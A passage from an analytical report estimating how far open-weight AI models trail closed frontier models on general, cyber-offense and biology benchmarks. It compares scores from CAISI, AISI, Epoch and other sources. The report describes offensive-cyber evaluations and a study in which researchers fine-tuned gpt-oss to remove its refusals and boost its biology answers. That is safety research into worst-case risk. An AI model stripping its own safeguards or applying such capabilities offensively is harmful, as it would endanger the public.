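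- The first model to pass a mark has often had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky early.
- Many benchmarks lack results for some important models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements were still usable, and the team overruled it in some cases, always to include more data.
- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private, so the study can't tell whether open-weight models struggle there because of the subject or because of the secrecy.

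Most of these problems would exaggerate the lag on private tests, so the factor of two is probably too high. The finding that the lag is longer on private tests is harder to doubt, because CAISI found the same pattern with its own tests and hardware. WeirdML is an extreme example. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models had still not matched o1's advance on that test after 11 months, although R1 had matched o1-preview on several other benchmarks in 4.3 months.

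The choice of private tests also matters, because open-weight models do badly on only some unfamiliar tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, wrote in April 2026 that these models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly strong on many other benchmarks.

### Tuning to public tests

A developer can raise a model's score on public tests without a matching gain in general ability. Test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may train on very similar tasks or try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Gradient, a company that compares models on its blog, cites Epoch AI's view that developers of open-weight models plausibly push harder on published tests, which would explain the longer lag on private ones. Interconnects reported many complaints of this kind about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

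Closed developers have the same temptation, but the WeirdML team speculates that they give in to it less because they have more business customers and therefore get more feedback from real use. If so, the lag on real work would be even longer than on private tests.

Developers' own tables keep showing open-weight models level with closed ones. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reported a score of 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software benchmark, just above Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. Tests that developers are unlikely to have prepared for are a good check on whether models were tuned to benchmarks. One candidate is Epoch's benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture, which uses 60 photos of three builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open-weight models about seven months behind on it, and six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Both lags are longer than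 the four-month average on Epoch's general index, but furniture assembly also tests vision, so tuning may not be the reason for the longer lag there.

### Subject matter and scoring

Two indices can give very different lags for the same model even if neither uses many secret questions. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3 is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at those. It did much worse on FrontierMath, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The ECI figure is scaling01's preliminary calculation from a handful of benchmarks, so the exact difference could change.

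A forecaster can learn almost nothing from Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3 about how close the model is to a dangerous capability. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none covered cyber, biology or chemistry.

When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index again in late 2026, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on added measures such as how often a model invents facts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 65 points, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

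The scoring rule can change whether open-weight or closed models lead on the same tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a cyber threat analysis benchmark. Under the benchmark's own scoring, the median open-weight model beat the median closed model on two stages, 0.63 to 0.43 and 0.92 to 0.80. Under the new scoring, closed models led on both, 0.70 to 0.63 and 0.96 to 0.84. The best open-weight and best closed models stayed within 0.04 of each other on every stage, so the scoring rule would have much less effect on the lag between them.

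CAISI's scoring of ARC-AGI-2 also differs from the official method, but this has little effect on the lag. The official scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are both about six points higher than CAISI's, so the gap between the two models is about the same.

### Hosting and token budgets

Testers often pay a hosting company to run the largest open-weight models. Software faults at the host can make a model perform slightly worse than its weights allow, and these faults are hard to detect. Private tests are especially exposed because testers need a host that promises not to keep their questions. The WeirdML team says that it, METR and Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) all use outside hosts for this reason. Poor hosting could therefore explain part of the longer lag on private tests. Using the developer's own service may not avoid the problem, since Interconnects thought some of Qwen 3.5's odd behaviour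 might come from errors on Alibaba's API.

Hosting is a weak explanation for the eight-month lag CAISI measured, however. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score of 90%. This check would catch a badly loaded model or a wrong setting, but it might miss a fault that appears only during long tasks with tools, where V4 Pro fell furthest behind.

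Unequal effort is a more serious objection. CAISI gave every model the same budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Output tokens count in full, new input at 23%, and total input, which includes everything the model rereads at each step, at 2%. The budget was 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek allowed V4 Pro up to 500 steps with as many as 512,000 tokens in view. A run of 500 steps averaging 100,000 tokens in view would use a million weighted tokens on rereading alone, twice CAISI's budget for SWE-bench Verified.

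V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's set-up and 74% in CAISI's. Opus 4.6 fell only from 80.8% to 79%, so V4 Pro lost about five points more. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) found a similar mismatch in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1, where scores on question-and-answer tests matched DeepSeek's but the SWE-bench Verified scores were far off. Even if V4 Pro's PortBench score was also five points too low, correcting it would leave V4 Pro about 11 points behind Opus 4.6.

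The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts on different models. When CAISI looked for an American model to compare with V4 Pro on cost, it ruled out those that cost significantly more per token or performed significantly worse. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left, so CAISI presumably excluded GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 because of their price. For a user with a fixed budget, V4 Pro's lag is probably somewhat shorter than eight months.

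Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, make a broader complaint that applies to both Epoch and CAISI. Both run coding tasks with a simple loop and command-line access, while developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert note that results obtained this way suggest models can't yet port applications between programming languages, although Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, has moved from Zig to Rust in a change of about a million lines. They want testers to use each model's preferred program and prompts. This would raise closed models' scores too, so it isn't clear that the lag would shrink. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

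Changing the prompt can move a model's score by more than the difference between leading models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. On the same tests, V4 Pro was at most three points behind GPT-5.5.

### A government grading its rivals

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and it was comparing American models with a Chinese one. Its mandate includes representing US interests abroad and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The headline of its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models mentioned their "shortcomings and risks". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI shows a widening one.

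A reader who distrusts CAISI can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions private. This is a general weakness of held-out tests. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed exam for AI models, argues that closed benchmarks delay tuning to the test but reduce outside scrutiny, and that it is hard to tell why a score changed without seeing the tasks. Testers can also run trials privately and publish only the results that suit them.

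CAISI's main answer is that it fixed its suite in advance and didn't choose tests based on results. That applies to the eight-month figure, which uses the whole suite, but not to the chart comparing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with CAISI's, because that chart shows only the tests on which V4 Pro lagged. The suite also changed between evaluations. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three on which V4 Pro had done worst. It placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, even though GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. Some of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

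Brand and Lambert attribute the large difference in CAISI's scores to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and the arithmetic of p(1 − p) supports their explanation. They also object that V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly an extrapolation. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the rest with its statistical model, which works if the same puzzles are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. CAISI gives no margin of error for this score, though it gives about ±3 points for the others.

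The effect on the combined score is probably modest. If V4 Pro's true score were 40%, its odds on that test would be about 1.4 times as high, which is worth 60 points on CAISI's scale, or perhaps 100 after allowing for the mix of easy and hard puzzles. The test has between a fifth and a third of the influence on the combined score, so V4 Pro would gain roughly 10 to 35 points there, compared with the 199 points by which it trailed Opus 4.6.

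Political bias is a poor explanation for the result as a whole. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote ARC-AGI-2. The WeirdML team, which found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, has no stake in American policy that would explain its finding. CAISI also reported results that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. A stronger criticism is that the eight-month estimate depends heavily on three tests, and a different but equally reasonable suite might have produced six. But for hazards that involve long, unfamiliar tasks with tools, those three tests are closer to the skills required than GPQA-Diamond or competition mathematics, so six to eight months is a better starting point than four.

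## Measuring the lag on cyber attack tasks

Researchers have published more lag estimates for cyberattack skill than for any other dangerous capability, and most fall between four and seven months. The tests range from short puzzles to simulated company networks that would take a human expert days. The lag tends to be longer on longer tests.

An attacker needs to find a flaw in some software (a vulnerability) and then write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Most published tests measure the second step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code is still hard enough to separate the best models, so the lag on that skill is hard to measure. It may be short, since AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

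### Short tasks and a simulated company network

In July 2026 AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and eight suit people with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate.

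GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models at cyber tasks from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags are shorter than the institute's figure for most of 2025.

GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, but the evidence for the hardest level is thin because it comes from only 40 attempts, five on each of eight tasks. Even if those attempts were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, compared with less than three for all 350 attempts together. The token limit is less of a worry, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

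The second part of the study used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must work through a 32-step attack on its own. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed per run.

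GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at cyber even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore at least seven months, which the institute's headline estimate of four to seven months slightly understates.

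AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, although the other ranges gave broadly similar results. It has far fewer ranges than tasks, and the results don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The steps also come in sequence, so a model that can't get past step 11 can't show whether it could do step 20. Ten runs that all stop at the same step therefore provide much less evidence than ten separate tests.

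The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. The lag might therefore be shorter for a user who made that effort.

### What the runs cost

AISI also compared what the models cost to run, using the prices that the developers advertise.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
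|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 | 1.8 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5, about $85 | V4 Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4 Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

The cost figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, so the open-weight models aren't cheap merely because they stopped early. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through third-party hosts rather than their developers.

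All the lags above compare models at the same token limit. At the same price, V4 Pro could make about 70 attempts on the range for every one by Opus 4.5. The lag at equal cost is therefore shorter on tasks where luck plays a large part and the model sometimes succeeds, but about the same on tasks where it lacks a necessary skill and every attempt fails at the same step.

### Lag as a fraction of the frontier's time horizon

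To measure AI models' cyber skill, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research estimated how long a skilled person needs for each task and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against that time. This gives a time horizon like METR's. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The study used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* lists seven benchmarks that the study used, from simple command-line exercises to CyberGym, which is built from real software flaws.

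The cyber time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released before GLM-5.2, trails the closed frontier by 5.7 months.

The doubling time and the lag have the same value by coincidence, since one measures how fast the closed frontier rises and the other how far behind GLM-5 is. Together they give the size of the capability gap. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months and a model is L months behind, then

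model's horizon = frontier's horizon × 2^(−L/D)

Because L and D are both 5.7 months, the exponent is −1, so GLM-5 has half the frontier's horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. At the same doubling time, a model four months behind would have 61% of the frontier's horizon, and a model seven months behind would have 43%.

If the lag and the frontier's doubling time both stay constant, a trailing model's time horizon remains a fixed fraction of the frontier's, but the gap in hours grows. A model at half the frontier's horizon is an hour and a half short when the frontier is at three hours, and six hours short when the frontier is at twelve. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the fraction falls. With a doubling time of four months, a lag of 5.7 months would leave a model with 37% of the frontier's horizon.

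The token budget affects these horizons more than the lag between open-weight and closed models does. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. Comparing a closed model at two million tokens with an open-weight model at ten million could therefore show no lag, provided that open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens. V4 Pro's result on "The Last Ones" is a reason to doubt that they always do. The Lyptus researchers conclude from the budget effect that they are still underestimating the rate of progress.

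An earlier study with a similar method shows why horizons from different set-ups shouldn't be plotted on one trend line. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports results from June 2025 on five benchmarks, with a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would need more than two years at either study's rate, but the studies were less than a year apart. Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task, and the change of method probably explains much of the jump.

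### Writing exploits

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two cyber benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the set of hacking puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws, all from after 2023, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Sixteen levels measure how powerful an exploit the model can build. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. The score is the share of all levels reached.

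| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI combined these results with older ones from two other cyber benchmarks, using the same kind of statistical model as for general ability but fitting it separately. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This four-month lag agrees with AISI's result on short tasks and is shorter than the six-month lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2's overall ability. On the puzzles alone, GLM-5.2 scored about seven points below the 46% Opus 4.6 had scored in CAISI's earlier evaluation. Each score has an error of about three points, so the difference could be chance, but the best guess is that GLM-5.2 is slightly weaker and the true lag slightly longer than four months.

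A four-month lag can coincide with a large capability gap. Mythos Preview scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though it reached its first users only about ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. Refusals don't explain GLM-5.2's lower score, because it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, is more favourable to GLM-5.2. It cites the safety nonprofit SaferAI as saying that the model is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than two months when GLM-5.2 came out, so the claim is too vague to estimate the lag from. It is also hard to reconcile with the 31-point gap between the two models on CAISI's puzzles.

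AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 used both ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

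K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done so, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

These figures show the capability gap in July and set a lower limit on the lag. Mythos Preview, which scored higher than K3 on ExploitBench, reached its first users on 7 April. K3's weights were released 111 days later, on 27 July, so K3's lag on this test is at least 3.6 months. The lag would be longer if an earlier closed model had also passed K3's score of 32%. GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports, so small differences between scores from different reports mean little. No open-weight model in the test had reached the highest level, and the lag there was still unknown.

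### Epoch's cyber index

The newest estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026. It places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's Cyber ECI.

Epoch's indices for other subjects, such as mathematics, simply reuse the relevant benchmarks from the general index. For cyber, Epoch AI adds 34 benchmarks and builds the index in three stages:

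1. Fit the general and cyber benchmarks together.
2. Hold the resulting difficulties and slopes fixed and estimate each model's capability again from its cyber results alone.
3. Rescale the results to the same two fixed points as the general index.

The margins of error come from 2,000 repeats of the second stage.

The third stage makes the cyber index rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the index can't be used to tell whether cyber skill is improving faster than general skill. Dividing a gap in cyber points by 14 points a year would also be a mistake. Stretching or shrinking the scale doesn't affect the lag, though, because a lag found by matching scores depends only on the order of the models, which stays the same.

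The benchmarks in the index measure different things. The first version, from June 2026, had about fifteen, including AISI's short tasks and two of its ranges, OpenAI's internal ranges, ExploitBench, and a set of flawed programs that handle cryptocurrency. One benchmark, CTI-REALM, covers defence. Some of the data came from Lyptus. Epoch, AISI and Lyptus therefore agree partly because they use some of the same test results.

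Epoch combined scores that aren't strictly comparable, some of them read off published charts. Some benchmarks report the average success rate of single attempts, while others count a task as solved if any of eight, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. Several benchmarks belong to closed developers, who report results mainly for their own models, so the scores of open-weight models probably rest more heavily on public tests. If public tests are easier to prepare for, as the comparison of public and private benchmarks suggests, the estimated lag of six to seven months could be too short.

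Some public cyber tests have also become too easy to be useful. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now last for months. In CyberGym, a model must write code that crashes a program, given a description of a real flaw. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, partly because some of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show what this does to a comparison. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports these scores:

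| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 would have no lag if measured on CyberGym alone, but on ExploitGym, which requires complete exploits of real flaws, it produced about half as many as Mythos 5.

### A better model with a longer lag

GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months, longer than the four months that AISI's short tasks and CAISI's cyber tests gave for GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, reports that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, although the two share a base model and differ only in post-training, the further training that follows the initial training on text.

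Part of the explanation is that Epoch's index includes harder and longer tests. The lag also depends on jumps in the capability of closed models. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Any open-weight model that falls short of those two April models is compared with an older closed model, so its measured lag is longer. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release is roughly late January or February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If GLM-5.3's capability is between that of the February and April models, its lag would be measured from February, as GLM-5.2's was on the short tasks. It would be about two months longer only because GLM-5.3 came out two months later.

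Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). As with Kimi K3, the lag should run to the release of the weights at the end of August, which adds another half a month.

Anthropic's account implies a shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and says that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities of the same kind. If both models crossed that threshold on release, the lag is about 4.7 months, from 7 April to the end of August. This conflicts with Epoch's index, on which GLM-5.3 matched a level that closed models reached before Mythos Preview existed.

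The most likely reason is that building some complete exploits is easier than matching Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues don't claim that the two models are equal, and Anthropic sells a competing model, so it has a commercial interest in a rival's release looking dangerous. Epoch's figure is better for forecasting the general level of cyber skill. The 4.7-month figure may be more accurate for forecasting when people could first download a model able to produce a working exploit without help, though it rests on one company's judgement.

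Comparisons with Mythos Preview also need to account for its two versions. Some testers used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. An open-weight model that matches published scores for "Mythos Preview" may have matched only the early version. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* placed open-weight models still below Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lag behind the April version was by then more than four months and still growing.

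### An eight-point difference in November 2026

A test by Vals AI, a company that builds benchmarks, seems to show a much smaller gap. According to the Russian news site the-geek.ru, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks across two simulated attacks. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, had the best score, 81%. The two models did equally well on some tasks. In one attack, the model worked in a mock company network that it could reach through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network to get access to another's.

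Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals, said that open-weight models are starting to catch up with the best restricted ones. The scores show a small capability gap on this test, but they don't show whether the lag is small, because that depends on when a closed model first scored 73%, and the report gives scores for only one date.

Converting eight points into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. In CAISI's earlier results, the closed frontier on CTF-Archive-Diamond rose from 46% with Opus 4.6 to 71% with GPT-5.5 in under three months. At that rate, eight points take less than a month. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI scored the same two models at 79% and 81%, and at that rate eight points take at least seven months. Without a history of closed models' scores on the Vals test, a forecaster can't tell which of these rates is closer to the rate on that test.

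Because Daybreak is restricted, an analyst who counts only models on general sale would need the best score among those, which the report doesn't give. It does give token costs, which were $17 to $46 for an attack with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 for one with DeepSeek. The price advantage seen in AISI's July tests has therefore persisted, and unlike the lag, it can be interpreted without past results.

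### Why long attacks show longer lags

| Kind of skill | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | AISI, 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Puzzles and exploits | CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Tasks ranked by human time | Lyptus, 291 tasks | GLM-5 | Earlier closed frontier | 5.7 months |
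| Mixed, mostly exploits | Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Full network attack | AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Full network attack | AISI, "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| Exploits | Joint test, ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | Below Mythos Preview | At least 3.6 months |
| Full network attack | Vals AI | DeepSeek | Not known | Not known |

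The obvious explanation for the longer lags on network attacks is that errors add up over many steps, so two models that look almost equal on single steps can differ widely on a long attack. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 32 steps in a row about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 72% of the time.

However, compounding explains a wider capability gap but not a longer lag. An open-weight model that gets each step right 95% of the time should match the earlier closed model with the same accuracy, on short and long tasks alike. Compounding lowers both models' scores equally and doesn't change the date of the match, so something else must account for the extra months.

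One possible explanation for the longer lag on long tasks is that short tasks are poor at telling similar models apart. When two models differ by a few points on 70 tasks, testers reasonably call them similar, and the open-weight model gets credit for matching a closed model that is slightly better. A long chain of steps magnifies the difference enough to measure. If so, the longer lag is more accurate, and the four-month lag on short tasks is partly a result of imprecise measurement, like Epoch's four-month lag on the general index.

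Another possible explanation is that long attacks need abilities that short tasks barely test, such as keeping track of a plan over millions of tokens and recovering from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some support for this. The security company tested GLM-5.2 on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research against real targets, and the model did best on the short tasks. V4 Pro's results also suggest this, since it matched a five-month-old model on short tasks but trailed a seven-month-old one on the range. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 fits this explanation too, but the model may instead have lacked a skill needed for a single step.

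The multi-stage scenarios that Irregular used are too hard to measure the lag of weaker models. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. When older closed models all score zero, an open-weight model that also scores zero could match any of them, so the test can't measure its lag until the open-weight model completes a run.

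Kimi K3 is the main exception to the pattern. It finished the full 32-step attack in one of ten runs but failed to reach the highest exploit level on any of 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on 20. K3 had more trouble with the deep technical problem than with the long sequence, so a test's length is only a rough guide to the lag, and the difficulty of its hardest step may matter as much.

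The right lag for a forecast depends on the attack. A lag of about seven months is the better starting point for a model that has to break into a network and move through it without help. The four to five months measured on short tasks are more relevant when a skilled human attacker does the planning and hands the model one step at a time.

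## Measuring the lag in biology and chemistry

AISI warns against applying its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber to other hazards. No research group appears to have published a comparable estimate for biology or chemistry, based on running the same tests on successive closed and open-weight models. The evidence consists of scattered scores, mostly for closed models, and one direct comparison that OpenAI made in August 2025. Forecasters can still use this evidence to estimate a useful range for the lag, though it is wider than the range for cyber.

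The lag figures in writing about biological risk seem to measure general ability rather than biological skill. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It gives no biology scores to support this figure. The paper on the same test, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's estimate from ECI, the general index, which is probably where the four months comes from. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, also from outside data on general ability.

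AISI has suitable tests, with more than 280 private, open-ended questions that it wrote in each of biology and chemistry. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models had scored 60% higher than the biology experts, which implies a score of about 61%, and were improving quickly in chemistry. But AISI plots only the best score so far and doesn't compare named models, so a reader can't tell when an open-weight model reached any of these levels.

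CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag in cyber and overall ability, but CAISI's biology test measured only whether the model would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. These response rates reflect the strength of the model's safeguards rather than its lag in biology.

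The most promising source for tracking the lag over time is a public dashboard that SecureBio launched in June 2026, with more than three years of scores for models from nine companies. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, built by the same method as ECI. An analyst could use the index to calculate a biology lag, as Epoch does with ECI, but SecureBio's announcement doesn't include one.

### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3

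Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker who had at least a million dollars for computing and could train an existing model further but not build one from scratch. As such an attacker might, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to answer biology questions better using a web browser. They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse.

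On OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, the further-trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It scored lower than o3 on the other three, which covered finding errors in laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments, and long written answers about biological threats. SecureBio also ran four of its own tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

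*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives a different figure for tacit knowledge, with gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points below the closed model. The two figures may refer to different versions of gpt-oss. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so neither figure shows a real difference on this skill.

OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025 and gpt-oss in early August, so on the tests where gpt-oss matched o3, the open-weight lag was just under four months. Counting from o3's announcement in December 2024 would make it about seven and a half months. Both figures are minimums, because an earlier closed model might have done as well and the study included none. On the three in-house tests where gpt-oss fell short, no open-weight model had yet matched o3.

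Wallace and colleagues didn't further train the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. Their training of gpt-oss used small data sets and simple tools, among other limits, so a better-equipped attacker might make it more capable than they did. Both problems could make open-weight models look further behind than they were. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, though it published enough detail for readers to see where gpt-oss came close to o3.

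The same further training did little to improve hacking. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3 on cyber tests, and without hints every model failed completely on the simulated networks. The gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which helped much with hacking.

The study also has evidence on whether leaving biology out of the training data lengthens the lag. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut made no visible difference. Removing much more data could still have an effect.

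### Scores from 2026

The open-weight models in OpenAI's study are now several generations old. SecureBio's four tests offer the most recent comparison, since both closed and open-weight models have taken them. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solving problems in virology experiments | 52.0% |
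| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Basic laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | Rare knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% |

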